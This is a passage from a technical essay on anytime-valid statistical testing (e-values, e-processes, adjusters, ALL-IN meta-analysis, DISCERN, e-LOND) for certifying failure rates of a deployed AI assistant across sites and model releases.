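All these rules merge scores that already need more data than a fixed-sample test. In the running example, the score needed 373 clean interactions and the fixed-sample test needed 299, a difference of 74. Other comparisons show a larger gap. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) considers 100 observations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, where the null hypothesis is that the mean is 0 and the true mean is 0.3. The standard fixed-sample test rejects the null with a probability of 91%. The probability falls to 79% for a sequential likelihood ratio that uses the true mean, and to 47% for one that estimates the mean from the data. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) reports a similar gap in another example, 90% against 44%, and states that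 existing anytime-valid methods often need nearly twice the sample to match a fixed-sample test.

Koning and van Meer show that this loss is avoidable if the evaluator fixes a maximum sample in advance. The evaluator chooses an ordinary test for that sample, then tracks the probability under the null that the test will reject. This probability starts at the test's error level and finishes at 1 or 0. Dividing it by its starting value gives an e-process that agrees with the fixed-sample test at the end.

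For the plan "reject if all 299 interactions are clean", the probability after n clean interactions is 0.99 to the power 299 − n. Its starting value is 0.99 to the power 299, so the e-process is

$$\frac{0.99^{\,299-n}}{0.99^{\,299}} \;=\; 0.99^{-n},$$

which is exactly the running score with q = 0. That score can also stop early, so the 74 extra interactions pay only for the ability to recover from a failure. A plan that tolerates one failure needs 473 interactions in total, compared with 574 for the score with q = 0.2% after one failure, but a second failure ends the plan for good.

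The evaluator can change such a plan midway. After 200 clean interactions out of the planned 299, the probability of a rejection under the null is 0.99 to the power 99, or about 37%. Koning and van Meer prove that the evaluator may use this probability as the error level of a new test on the data still to come. For instance, the evaluator could instead reject if at most one of the next 214 interactions fails, and the overall error would stay below 5%.

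Holmes and Walker use the same prediction differently. They reject the null hypothesis as soon as the prediction passes a high threshold, which they set by simulation. In their example, this test had 91% power and a maximum sample about 2% larger than the fixed-sample test's. They also reanalyzed data on aspirin from a stroke trial with 19,397 participants, following the outcomes over 15 months. The prediction passed the threshold after 7 months of data.

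Clinical trials have used a related approach for more than 30 years, in adaptive designs that let researchers change a trial partway through. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) shows that these designs are formally equivalent to tests based on sequentially valid e-values, and that e-value tests often leave part of their permitted error unused. In the running example, if a system fails in exactly 1% of interactions, its score with q = 0.2% has a 2.4% chance of reaching 20 within 373 interactions and a 3.5% chance within 574. The chance gets close to the permitted 5% only if monitoring continues forever. An evaluator who is certain to stop at 574 therefore leaves 1.5 percentage points of permitted error unused and loses some power.

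A test also loses power when its e-value can jump far past the threshold. If an e-value equals 80 with probability 1/80 under the null and 0 otherwise, a test with a threshold of 20 wrongly rejects only 1.25% of the time, though it is allowed 5%. Brannath and Fischer recover the unused error by converting each stage's e-value into an exact p-value and then relaxing the rejection rule until the total error is 5%. The new test rejects whenever the old one does, and sometimes in other cases. Their method requires knowing the e-values' worst-case distribution under the null, and their detailed proof assumes continuous distributions.

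A different way to regain power is to lower the threshold of 20, which allows for the worst possible distribution of the e-value under the null. That distribution puts all its probability on exactly 0 and 20. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Improved E-Value Thresholds with Applications to Multiple and Sequential Testing*, rule it out by assuming that the e-value has a smooth density whose slope is never steeper than a known limit L. If L is at least 4/9, the threshold

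$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(1-\frac{\sqrt2\,(1-\alpha)^{3/2}}{3\sqrt L}\right)$$

keeps the error within α. At α = 5% this is about 11.3 for L = 1, 15.6 for L = 4 and 19.1 for L = 100. The paper also cites earlier work that roughly halves the threshold for small α if the density is decreasing or has a single peak.

These thresholds are of limited use for the scores here. The score in the 1% example is discrete, so it has no density. Even for continuous data, a score based on many observations is usually very close to zero under the null, which makes its density steep there and moves the threshold back towards 20. The lower threshold also applies only to a single look. For continuous monitoring, Shen and colleagues keep the threshold at 1/α and instead adjust the individual factors, under a further assumption about the density at zero.

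### What the price buys

A test that uses its entire permitted error must end with a score of either 0 or 1/α, and more data can never raise a score of 0. Brannath and Fischer give this as a reason to accept some loss of power. If a hospital's score is 12 when its budget runs out, someone can resume the count a year later, without having planned to, and reach 20 with 64 more clean interactions, provided that the null still describes the same system. An evaluator who had followed a fixed plan and narrowly missed could not continue from that result.

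Whether this flexibility is worth the lost power depends on how well the evaluator can plan. *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) recommends open-ended monitoring where data are plentiful, as on large online platforms. It favors designs with a fixed maximum sample and a few planned looks where each observation is costly, as in clinical trials. AI deployments resemble both, since interactions are plentiful but careful grading is expensive. A planned test seems better suited to a pre-release evaluation with a fixed budget, and an open-ended score to a system that will stay in use for an unknown time.

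Early stopping can also make up for some of the lost power. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) studies surveys in which people choose between profiles whose features vary at random. With moderate effects and sample sizes, anytime-valid tests often had at least a 50% chance of stopping early, and they frequently reduced the planned sample by more than 25% on average. When the true effects were 25% larger than the researchers had expected, the average reduction was more than 20%.

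Planned tests have a further drawback when their scores are pooled. Suppose 50 independent sites each follow the 299-interaction plan, and the assistant's true failure rate is 0.1% everywhere. About 37 sites see no failures and finish with a score of 20, while the other 13 or so see at least one failure and finish with 0. The product is 0 and the average is about 15. Both are below 20, so neither rejects the global null, even though 37 sites have rejected their own nulls. If the sites instead used scores with q = 0.2%, the product would typically pass 20 after about ten interactions per site, and the average after a little over 400.

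## What if results at one site decide when another starts or stops?

Teams that run an AI system at many sites usually watch them on one dashboard, and a bad week at one hospital may lead a manager to stop the count at another. An e-process is valid only for stopping decisions that use the information in its own filtration. If hospital B's e-process uses only B's log, its guarantee may not hold when the manager also uses hospital A's log to decide when to stop.

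If the hospitals are independent, the extra information is harmless. Knowing what happened at A does not help anyone predict the next interaction at B, so B's next factor F has the same expected value with or without A's log:

$$\mathbb{E}[F \mid \text{both logs}] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[F \mid \text{B's log}] \;\le\; 1 .$$

B's score is then an e-process for someone who sees everything, and the team may stop any count whenever it likes.

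This can fail if the hospitals share causes. Take the earlier example of a jailbreak that needs a month to spread, so that B's February factor always equals A's January factor. Each factor is 2 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 otherwise, which is fair to someone who reads only B's log. But a manager who sees A's January factor on the dashboard can close B's count before February if that factor was 0.5, and let it run through February if it was 2. B's expected score is then 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 4/3 instead of 1. If jailbreaks keep spreading this way and the manager always closes B's count just before its first factor of 0.5, the expected score is 2.

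### Stopping after five zeros in a row

The same problem can arise within a single stream of data if the score uses only a summary of the data. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (Choe and Ramdas, 2026) compares two scores for testing whether a sequence of zeros and ones is random, meaning that the observations are independent and all have the same chance of being 1. The first is an e-process for someone who sees the full data. The second, a conformal test martingale, uses only numbers that measure how unusual each observation is compared with the earlier ones. It is valid for someone who sees those numbers but not the data behind them.

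Choe and Ramdas generated 10,000 random sequences in which 30% of the observations were ones, so the null was true, and stopped each sequence at the first five zeros in a row. When stopped, the score that used the full data had a mean of 0.25, while the conformal score had a mean of 1.39, which is above the limit of 1. Zeros seem to push the conformal score up, so waiting for five in a row tends to mean stopping when the score is high. This stopping rule lies outside the conformal score's filtration because it is impossible to tell from the numbers the score uses when five zeros in a row have occurred.

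Averaging the two scores doesn't solve the problem. An average of e-values is valid if every input is valid, and here one input isn't. The average at this stopping time would be about 0.82, which is below 1 only because the other score was so low. With three quarters of the weight on the conformal score, the average would be about 1.1. The evaluator also can't use only the coarser information, because the conformal numbers alone aren't enough to calculate the other score.

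### Adjusters

An adjuster is a function that repairs such a score by reducing it. It takes the highest value that the score has reached so far, which is at least 1 because the score starts there. A function A that never decreases is an adjuster if

$$\int_1^\infty \frac{A(e)}{e^2}\,de \;\le\; 1 .$$

The condition comes from Ville's inequality, by which the highest score ever reached is at least x with probability at most 1/x under the null. In the worst case the probability is exactly 1/x, so the highest score has density 1/x², and the integral is the expected value of the adjusted score. For A(e) = √e − 1, it is

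$$\int_1^\infty \big(e^{-3/2}-e^{-2}\big)\,de \;=\; 2-1 \;=\; 1 ,$$

so this function is an adjuster. It turns a score of 400 into 19.

The adjusted score is valid no matter what information someone uses to decide when to stop. The score never falls, so its value at any time is at most its limiting value, which has an expected value of at most 1. *Dynamic e-closure for online hypotheses with any-time-valid evidence* (2026) states the general rule that a score that can only rise is valid at every stopping time exactly when its limiting value has an expected value of at most 1.

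Choe and Ramdas recommend a different adjuster as the default, (e − 1 − log e)/(log e)², which is a mixture of simpler ones. It lowered the mean of the conformal score after five zeros from 1.39 to 0.60. The table compares the two adjusters.

| Highest score so far | √e − 1 | Mixture adjuster |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 400 | 19 | 10.9 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 118 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | about 5,240 |

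For large scores, the mixture adjuster roughly divides the score by the square of its logarithm. This is the "logarithmic cost" that Choe and Ramdas describe, and it matters less as evidence accumulates. The square root shrinks very large scores much more, but it keeps more of the moderate scores that a safety evaluator is likely to have. A hospital with no failures still needs 757 interactions to reach a score of 20 with the square root and about 850 with the mixture, compared with 373 without adjustment. The evaluator has to choose the adjuster before seeing the scores.

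To merge scores from different filtrations, Choe and Ramdas apply an adjuster to any score that isn't already valid for someone with all the information, then average all the scores with weights fixed in advance. In their simulation of a sequence whose behavior changed for 100 steps, the conformal score rose to about 10,000 and the combined score to about 100. When the sequence returned to normal, the conformal score gradually fell, while the combined score kept its highest value. In another simulation, where each observation depended on the one before, the conformal score stayed low and the combined score grew along with the other score in the average.

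Keeping the highest value suits an alarm test because a past problem still needs investigating. It requires more caution in a certification test, because a hospital's adjusted score stays high even if the assistant starts failing there.

Choe and Ramdas prove that if an increasing function of the highest score works for every null, every e-process and every richer filtration, it must satisfy the integral condition that defines an adjuster. The theorem doesn't rule out better methods for a particular problem, or general methods that use something other than the highest score.

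### When the evaluator can avoid adjusting

Many decisions need no adjustment. Ville's inequality limits the chance that a score ever reaches 20, no matter who stops the count or what else they have read. In the jailbreak example, the manager can raise B's expected score to 2, but the chance of stopping at 20 or more is still at most 5%. Choe and Ramdas prove more generally that a bound on the probability of an error still holds when the decision to stop uses extra information, while a bound on an expected value may not.

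An evaluator testing only the global null can therefore compare the highest of the three hospital scores with 60. In the running example, hospital A has a score of 400, so this test rejects. Adjusting all three scores with the square root and then averaging them gives less than 9, although the unadjusted average is about 150. The minimum rule also needs no adjustment if the evaluator uses it only to reject at 20, because the minimum cannot reach 20 unless the score of an unsafe site does.

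Adjustment matters when the evaluator wants to use a stopped score as an e-value, for instance to average it with other scores or multiply it by next year's. Even then, the company can avoid adjustment by averaging the scores on a date fixed in advance, or by letting only people who have not seen the other hospitals' logs decide when to stop. It can also design each site's score to be fair given all the logs, which averaging within periods already requires.

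### Opening new sites because earlier ones did well

Results at one site can also decide whether another site opens. A company might try its assistant at one hospital and expand only if the pilot goes well. Medical researchers do the same when they run a second trial because the first was promising. This is a problem for ordinary meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of results from several studies, because it assumes that the number of studies does not depend on their results.

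ter Schure and Grünwald (2019), in *Accumulation Bias in Meta-Analysis*, call the resulting error accumulation bias. It differs from publication bias, in which researchers run studies and then hide the disappointing ones. With accumulation bias, the missing studies never took place. Each new study is unbiased given that someone decided to run it, but a series that has grown long is likely to contain lucky early results.

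ter Schure (2021), in *Accumulation Bias*, gives an extreme example. Researchers study treatments that have no effect, and run another study only after a significant success, up to a maximum of three. With an error level of 2.5%, only one treatment in 1,600 gets a third study, because the first two must both be false positives. Among the treatments with three studies, an ordinary meta-analysis finds a significant benefit 88% of the time.

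Ter Schure and Grünwald simulate a milder version, in which inconclusive results sometimes lead to another study. At a nominal error rate of 5%, the actual rate is 10% for a series of two studies, 23% for three, 40% for four and 53% for five. They chose the probabilities to make the effect easy to see, not to be realistic. Subtracting the average bias would not fully correct the test, because selection also changes the shape of the distribution. For three studies, the shift in the average alone would give an error rate of 18%, not 23%.

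The bias can also be downward. *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis* describes researchers who run a third trial only when the first two disagree. If the treatment works, every three-trial series includes a trial that missed the effect, so the pooled estimate tends to be too low.

### Why a product of e-values survives these decisions

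Suppose the hospitals' e-values are independent, and each is 3 with probability 1/4 and 1/3 with probability 3/4, so its expected value is 1. The company opens a second hospital only if the first has an e-value of 3.

| First hospital | Second hospital | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | never opens | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 3/16 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/16 | 9 |

The product has an expected value of 1/4 + 3/16 + 9/16 = 1, so it is a valid e-value. Among the projects that reach two hospitals, the average product is 3 rather than 1 because of accumulation bias. The projects that end after one hospital have a lower average, which brings the overall average back to 1.

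This also means the 5% error level applies across all projects that begin a pilot, including those that never expand. A regulator who sees only systems that have spread to many hospitals sees a selected group, in which misleadingly high scores may be much more common.

*ALL-IN meta-analysis* turns this idea into a method for clinical trials. ALL-IN stands for "Anytime Live and Leading INterim". The pooled score is the product of the trials' running e-values, and a trial with no data yet contributes a factor of 1. Trials may join at any time, even because the pooled score looks promising.

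In the paper's illustration, the null is that a Covid-19 vaccine prevents at most 30% of cases, and the bet is that it prevents 50%. With equal numbers of people in both groups, each infection in the placebo group multiplies the score by 1.13, and each one in the vaccine group multiplies it by 0.81. Pfizer and BioNTech's trial had 162 cases in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, for a score of about 118 million. CureVac's trial had 145 and 83, for a score of 1.84. That is weak evidence against the null, but a later trial could add to it.

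The product also makes it easy to plan the next study. If the threshold is 400 and the first trial has reached 8, the next one has to reach 50. In the running example, if one hospital has a score of 5, the next needs a score of 4, which takes 173 clean interactions.

### The BCG trials

The method was first used in the meta-analyses of BCG vaccine trials mentioned earlier. For infections among healthcare workers, the organizers set the threshold at 400 and designed the test around a 20% reduction, the smallest effect they considered worthwhile. A steering committee decided whether to include each trial before anyone in the discussion knew its results. It also kept trials in healthcare workers apart from trials in elderly people, because it thought the vaccine might help one group and harm the other.

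The people who uploaded data could eventually see every trial's score on a shared dashboard. Randomization protects the comparison within each trial from shared causes, so each trial's score was valid even for someone who could see all the others.

The evidence for a benefit stayed weak. In the Dutch trial, 96 people in the vaccine group and 110 in the control group became infected, and the revised version of *ALL-IN meta-analysis* reports an e-value of 1.88. A low e-value does not show that a vaccine has no effect, so the researchers also calculated confidence intervals that stay valid under continuous monitoring. In a secondary analysis of seven trials, the infection rate with the vaccine was 0.98 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.27. The 2026 paper states that researchers could have concluded by the end of 2020 that the vaccine had no clinically relevant benefit.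 This claim seems a little strong, because the later seven-trial interval still includes a 20% reduction. But a conventional meta-analysis of nine trials, *The Impact of Bacillus Calmette-Guérin (BCG) Revaccination on COVID-19 Infection*, also found no protection, with an odds ratio for symptomatic infection of 1.05 and an interval from 0.94 to 1.17.

Ter Schure and her coauthors describe the method's limits in that paper, published in August 2026. The intervals extend about three standard errors on each side of the estimate, compared with about two in a conventional analysis. Matching the conventional width at a given moment would take roughly 2.4 times as much data, although stopping early can offset much of this on average. The extra width has no benefit if nobody will add to the evidence and earlier results did not influence which trials took place. Their example is five trials of the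 drug tecovirimat against mpox, which began independently under a common protocol. The outbreak subsided, further trials became unlikely, and conventional intervals were valid. The method is also inefficient when the analyst can set a maximum sample size or enforce a stopping rule.

### What carries over to AI deployments

A company may open new sites because earlier ones did well, order more grading where results conflict, or abandon a site, without planning any of this in advance. The product of the sites' e-values stays valid if each new site's e-value has an expected value of at most 1 under the null, given everything known when that site opens. The company doesn't need to know how many sites there will be or describe its rule for choosing them.

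The hospitals have to agree on what counts as a failure and on the 1% limit so that they all test the same null, just as the BCG trials agreed on what counted as an infection. Without a common null, the product may still be valid against the global null, but rejecting the global null shows only that at least one of several different claims holds. The company should also decide which sites belong together before it sees their results, as the BCG committee did.

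A closed site's score has to stay in the product. If the company dropped hospital C's score of 0.1 in the running example, the product would rise from 2,000 to 20,000 without any new evidence.

The company also has to fix the stakes and the start of each count in advance, because someone who searches old logs for a good starting point will eventually find one. A system that fails in exactly 1% of interactions takes about 4,100 interactions on average to produce a run of 373 clean ones, and starting the count at the beginning of that run would give a score above 20. Data from before the decision to start counting can help set the stakes, but should not add to the score.

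A certification test has no placebo group, so it lacks the protection from shared causes that randomization gave the BCG trials. Before multiplying the scores, the company needs a reason to believe that each site's next factor is fair even to someone who has read all the logs. Adjusters don't provide that reason, because they only make a single score safe to stop, and multiplying scores with a shared cause remains unsafe.

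## Can evidence from earlier model versions count for a new release?

A hospital that grades 50 interactions a week needs more than seven weeks to collect 373 clean ones. If the developer replaces the model every month, no release stays in use long enough for its score to reach 20. Carrying the score over from one release to the next produces a valid e-value, but it does not support a claim about the model now in use.

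Suppose four successive releases of the assistant each reach a score of 20 in the certification test. The fifth has two failures in its first 202 interactions, which gives it a score of 0.2. The product of the five scores is 32,000. The evaluator may multiply these scores even though the developer designed each release after seeing how the earlier ones did, as long as each unsafe release's factors are fair given that history. But the product is evidence only against the global null that all five releases were unsafe, and the first release's score was already enough to reject that. The evidence about the fifth release is its own score of 0.2. If the fifth release had failed in each of its first five interactions, the product would be about 51.

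A company can make this mistake unintentionally by letting the running score continue when it installs an update, which makes the score a product over releases. In an alarm test, carrying the score over delays alarms. After 50 clean interactions on each of four safe releases, the alarm score is down to about 0.017, so the fifth release would need seven failures in a row to bring it to 20, instead of the three needed from a score of 1. Both kinds of score should restart at 1 with each release.

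If the evaluator uses one stake throughout and fixes the total length in advance, the argument for the fleet average also works for releases. The product is then an e-value against the null that the failure rate, averaged over all graded interactions, is at least 1%. An insurer concerned with total harm since launch may want to know this average, but a hospital deciding whether to keep using the assistant needs to know about the current release. The fifth release supplied only 202 of the 1,694 graded interactions, so if the first four never failed, the average would be below 1% even if the fifth failed in 8% of its interactions.

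An earlier version's score does not carry over to a new release. Some safety engineers conclude that the earlier evidence no longer counts either. *Certified Control* (2021), on self-driving cars, holds that changing the code invalidates the statistical evidence from miles already driven. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise requires that tests supporting a reliability claim use the same version of the software. However, the old data can still help in two ways.

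### Old results as a guide to the stake

The new release's score starts at 1 and uses only that release's data, but an evaluator can use the old log to set the stake. Suppose the last release failed in about 0.2% of interactions, and the new one has the same true rate. With q = 0.2%, the new score needs about 620 interactions for its expected logarithm to reach log 20. A cautious evaluator with no earlier data might have chosen q = 0.8%, and would need about 1,910. The old log therefore reduces the number of graded interactions needed by almost 1,300.

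If the old log is misleading, the evaluator's test is still valid but has less power. If the new release fails in 0.6% of interactions, the score computed with q = 0.2% tends to shrink, while the score computed with q = 0.8% would reach 20 after about 4,500 interactions. Averaging the two scores guards against a wrong guess. The average reaches 20 after about 770 interactions if the true failure rate is 0.2%, and after about 5,500 if it is 0.6%.

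### Believing that the new version is no worse

Developers usually expect an update to be an improvement, and Bayesian methods can use that expectation to justify counting old evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven without failure in winter and now has to drive in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confident that the chance of failure in each season is at most 1 in 10,000 per driving scenario. The method calculates how confident the assessor can be that the chance of failure in summer is at most 1 in 1,000, using the least favorable starting probabilities that fit these beliefs.

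With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter data, the confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. Those 1,000 older winter scenarios replace only about 120 new summer ones, and further winter data add less and less. The software stays the same throughout this example, and the researchers leave software updates to future work.

An earlier study, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), does cover new versions and found an apparent paradox. To claim with 95% confidence that a car was 100 times safer than human drivers, version A needed 69 million miles without a fatality. Version B then needed 170 million of its own, although the assessor was 80% confident that B was at least as safe as A. The calculation for A included the assessor's direct, if limited, confidence that the engineers had met their safety goal,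 which the calculation for B replaced with the weaker belief that B was probably no worse than A.

In both examples, the value of the old evidence depends on how strongly someone believes that the new conditions or software are no worse. An evaluator who can run both versions on the same inputs can measure the difference instead.

### Measuring how much the new version differs

If the new version fails on an interaction, then either the old version would have failed on it too, or the two versions disagree. Let p_old and p_new be the versions' failure rates, and let d be the rate at which they disagree, all on the same traffic. Then

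$$p_{\text{new}} \;\le\; p_{\text{old}} + d .$$

Before seeing the data, the evaluator splits the 1% limit into two parts, a and b, with a + b = 1%. If the new version fails in at least 1% of interactions, then p_old must be at least a, or d must be at least b, because otherwise their sum would be below 1%. The evaluator therefore needs evidence against both possibilities. Let E_old be an e-value against "the old failure rate is at least a" and E_dis an e-value against "the disagreement rate is at least b". By the minimum rule,

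$$E_{\text{new}} \;=\; \min\big(E_{\text{old}},\,E_{\text{dis}}\big)$$

is a valid e-value against the null that the new release is unsafe.

For example, take a = 0.4% and b = 0.6%, and suppose the old version's log has 20 failures in 10,000 graded interactions. With a stake of 0.2%, E_old is about 472. For the disagreement score, a stake of 0.12% multiplies the score by about 1.0048 when the versions agree and by 0.2 when they don't. The score passes 20 after 622 interactions without a disagreement, or after about 1,040 if the versions disagree on 0.12% of inputs. A direct test of the new version would take a similar number of interactions, but a person would have to grade every one, whereas a computer can compare the two versions' outputs.

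The saving depends on several assumptions:

1. All three rates refer to the same traffic. If a new jailbreak has appeared since the old log ended, the old version's failure rate today may be higher than it was.
2. Identical outputs receive identical grades. If the comparison looks only at the recommended drug and a failure can lie in the explanation, two versions can agree while only the new one fails.
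3. Both versions receive the same inputs. In a long conversation, the user's second message depends on the first reply, so the evaluator can compare only single replies to the same history.
4. The inputs for the disagreement score played no part in training or choosing the new version, and both scores meet the usual conditions for a running score.
5. The evaluator fixes a, b and the stakes before seeing either set of data.

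The minimum rule allows the two sets of data to depend on each other. The last condition is often hard to meet in practice, because the evaluator has usually read the old log by the time an update arrives. One solution is to declare several possible splits when the old version launches, calculate the minimum for each, and average the results.

The bound's main weakness is that it treats every disagreement as a possible failure. An update that corrects 3% of the old version's answers and makes none worse has a disagreement rate of 3%, so this method can never certify it against a 1% limit.

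### Grading only the disagreements

An evaluator can deal with larger updates by grading some of the inputs on which the two versions disagree. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, turns this idea into a protocol, DISCERN, that tests whether the new version's error rate exceeds the old one's by less than a tolerance ε. When the versions give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so the input doesn't affect the difference in error rates and needs no label (the correct answer supplied by a person).

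DISCERN has two stages. It first runs both models on unlabeled traffic and certifies the update without labels if the disagreement rate is clearly below ε. Otherwise, it requests labels for a random sample of the disagreements and uses them to estimate the difference between the models, weighting each one to account for the sampling. It issues a certificate when the difference is clearly below ε and an alarm when it is clearly above zero. Both stages remain valid under continuous monitoring.

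The number of labels needed depends on the disagreement rate ρ. Estimating the difference to within ε takes on the order of ρ/ε² interactions, because the difference varies only where the models disagree. With DISCERN, only a fraction ρ of these interactions can need a label, so it takes about ρ²/ε² labels instead of about ρ/ε² for labeling them all. Balachandran proves that no valid method can do better, apart from constant and logarithmic factors.

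Most of the experiments used small classifiers with known correct answers. At a tolerance of 1%, 56% of the 1,672 audits of harmless updates ended without using any labels. Harmless updates with too much disagreement for the first stage needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when the same method labeled every input. The alarm caught 651 of 660 updates that lowered accuracy by at least two percentage points, and it raised no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities. One harmful change that an engineer might have thought safe was a compression step that halved the rank of the classifier's weight matrix. It typically lowered accuracy by 14 points, while storing the weights at lower precision barely lowered it.

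The decision to request a label must not depend on what the label will be. If staff send an interaction for labeling because a user complained about it, the sample contains too many failures and the guarantee no longer holds. But a second model may choose the disagreements that look most suspicious, and a bad choice only wastes labels. The basic method also assumes stable traffic. When Balachandran added sudden shifts, the method's 95% intervals missed the running average they were meant to track in 15.9% of streams. Restarting the intervals every 2,000 inputs reduced the error for each window to 6.5%.

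DISCERN compares two versions, so certifying that the new one is at most slightly worse than an unsafe predecessor does not show that it is safe. To support a claim about the 1% limit, the evaluator could replace E_dis in the minimum with an e-value against "the new version is worse by at least b". Updates that mostly correct errors could then pass.

Small losses can also add up across updates. Balachandran divides one error budget among all future updates, which limits the chance of ever issuing a false certificate. But even if every certificate is correct, ten updates that are each less than one point worse than the version before can lose almost ten points in total. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, therefore compares the capabilities that an update must not damage with a fixed reference version instead of the latest release.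 Replacing the reference requires a separate test, and the losses permitted across these replacements add up to a stated bound.

### Changes that the developer declares in advance

Updates are often meant to change many answers. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, give the example of a new company policy that affects 8.9% of a model's traffic and changes 23.7% of the decisions there. Even if nothing else changed, the old and new versions would disagree on 2.1% of all inputs. Usama and Qadir therefore test whether an update changed behavior only where it was meant to.

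Before training, the developer declares which region of inputs the update should affect, called the declared change envelope, and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of it so that nobody can redraw the region later. Leakage is the proportion of inputs outside the region for which the model's decision changes. Measuring it requires no labels. For a tolerance fixed in advance, the test uses the running score from the 1% example but counts changed decisions instead of failures. If the scores for several stakes are averaged, the test can certify that leakage is below 2% after 172 inputs from outside the region with no changed decisions.

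The main experiments used multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. In most of them, Usama and Qadir trained two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Only about 7–36% of the decisions that the medical, legal and policy updates changed were inside the declared region. The medical update to Qwen changed 9.9% of decisions on other subjects. Accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 points, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed a problem, even though 7.7% of decisions on those subjects had switched between right and wrong.

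The policy update was meant to move science and technology news into the business category. It did so for 83% of the articles, but about 90% of the decisions it changed had nothing to do with classifying news. In the training data, science was always option D and business option C, and the model had partly learned to prefer C. Shuffling the options during training reduced Qwen's leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%.

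Usama and Qadir reduced leakage much further with anchoring, which penalizes the new model for departing from the old one's answers on unlabeled prompts. The training objective becomes

$$\text{task loss} \;+\; \beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_{\text{new}})\big],$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the new model's answer probabilities are from the old model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A decision can change only if the KL divergence on that input is at least g²/2, where g is the gap between the old model's probabilities for its two favorite options. If those are 60% and 20%, for instance, the divergence has to reach 0.08. Keeping it small protects all but the closest decisions.

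The table gives the leakage with and without anchoring, at β = 1.

| Update | Qwen, plain | Qwen, anchored | Llama, plain | Llama, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Policy | 21.8% | 1.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

With a stronger penalty where necessary, all six anchored updates were certified to have leakage below 5% after 200 to 1,750 unlabeled inputs. None of the plain LoRA updates were. Anchoring preserved the policy change but reduced Qwen's already small medical gain. It also worked for models of up to 72 billion parameters, but most updates to a third model family, Mistral, were not certified.

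A low average can hide a large change in one group of questions. One anchored update to Qwen, meant to edit 400 facts, had only 5.3% leakage overall but changed about 90% of the answers to a group of questions about related entities. Each group that matters therefore needs a separate test, just as each hospital does when a fleet average could hide a bad one.

Open-ended chat failed to certify for a more basic reason. Even the unchanged model does not reproduce its own answers, because processing the same prompts in different batches causes tiny numerical differences that can change the content of a long reply. Re-running the old model in different batches changed the substance of 21.4% of Qwen's replies and 11.4% of Llama's, as judged by a third model. Anchored updates changed 23–36% and plain ones 40–51%, so no update could be certified at a limit of 5% or even 10%. Usama and Qadir suggest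 using computing methods whose results do not depend on the batch, or certifying only the change beyond this background level.

The background level is much lower for multiple-choice answers, at 0.71% for Qwen and 0.95% for Llama. Both figures still exceed the disagreement bound in the earlier example, b = 0.6%, so neither model could be expected to pass a comparison with itself. A 5% leakage certificate is also far too coarse for a 1% safety limit, because the failure rate outside the region could still rise by up to five percentage points. The evaluator still has to grade the new version's output when safety standards are this strict.

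Regulators have begun to accept changes that a developer declares in advance. Under *Article 43* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission online edition), changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning after release do not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified them at the initial conformity assessment. Under *Recital 128*, other changes that may affect compliance make it a new system, which should undergo a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, warns that the intended purpose and risk class of general-purpose systems and agents can be hard to determine.

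The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called the predetermined change control plan. Under such a plan, a manufacturer can make changes that the FDA has authorized in advance without filing a new marketing application (law firm Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Usama and Qadir point out that both the EU and the US rules assume there is evidence that an update stayed within its declared limits. Their experiments suggest that developers cannot take this for granted, even for narrow updates.

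### Approving one release after another

Errors also accumulate when a company tests every release separately. If each test has a 5% chance of approving an unsafe release, a company that tests 20 unsafe candidates can expect to approve about one. Guo simulated an automated search in which no candidate was a real improvement in both environments. Each test was valid on its own, but by the 500th candidate the search had made at least one false adoption in 99.9% of runs. The search then uses the falsely adopted model as the starting point for later candidates.

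e-LOND, a method from Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, limits the false discovery rate, here the expected proportion of approved releases that are unsafe. (A later section covers e-BH, a related method for sites that the evaluator judges together.) The company first divides its error level α among present and future releases, using fixed shares γ₁, γ₂, … that add up to at most 1. If it has approved R earlier releases, it approves release t when

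$$E_t \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\alpha_t}, \qquad \alpha_t = \alpha\,\gamma_t\,(R+1) .$$

Suppose the company plans ten releases with equal shares and an α of 5%. The threshold is 200 for the first release, 100 after one approval and 67 after two. If the company approves the first nine, the threshold for the tenth is 20. If the first release has no failures, it needs 659 interactions to reach 200, while a single test with a threshold of 20 would need 373.

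The proof is short. Approving release t brings the number of approvals to R + 1, and later approvals can only increase it. A false approval at t therefore adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the final proportion of false approvals. It happens only if α_tE_t is at least 1, so its contribution is never more than

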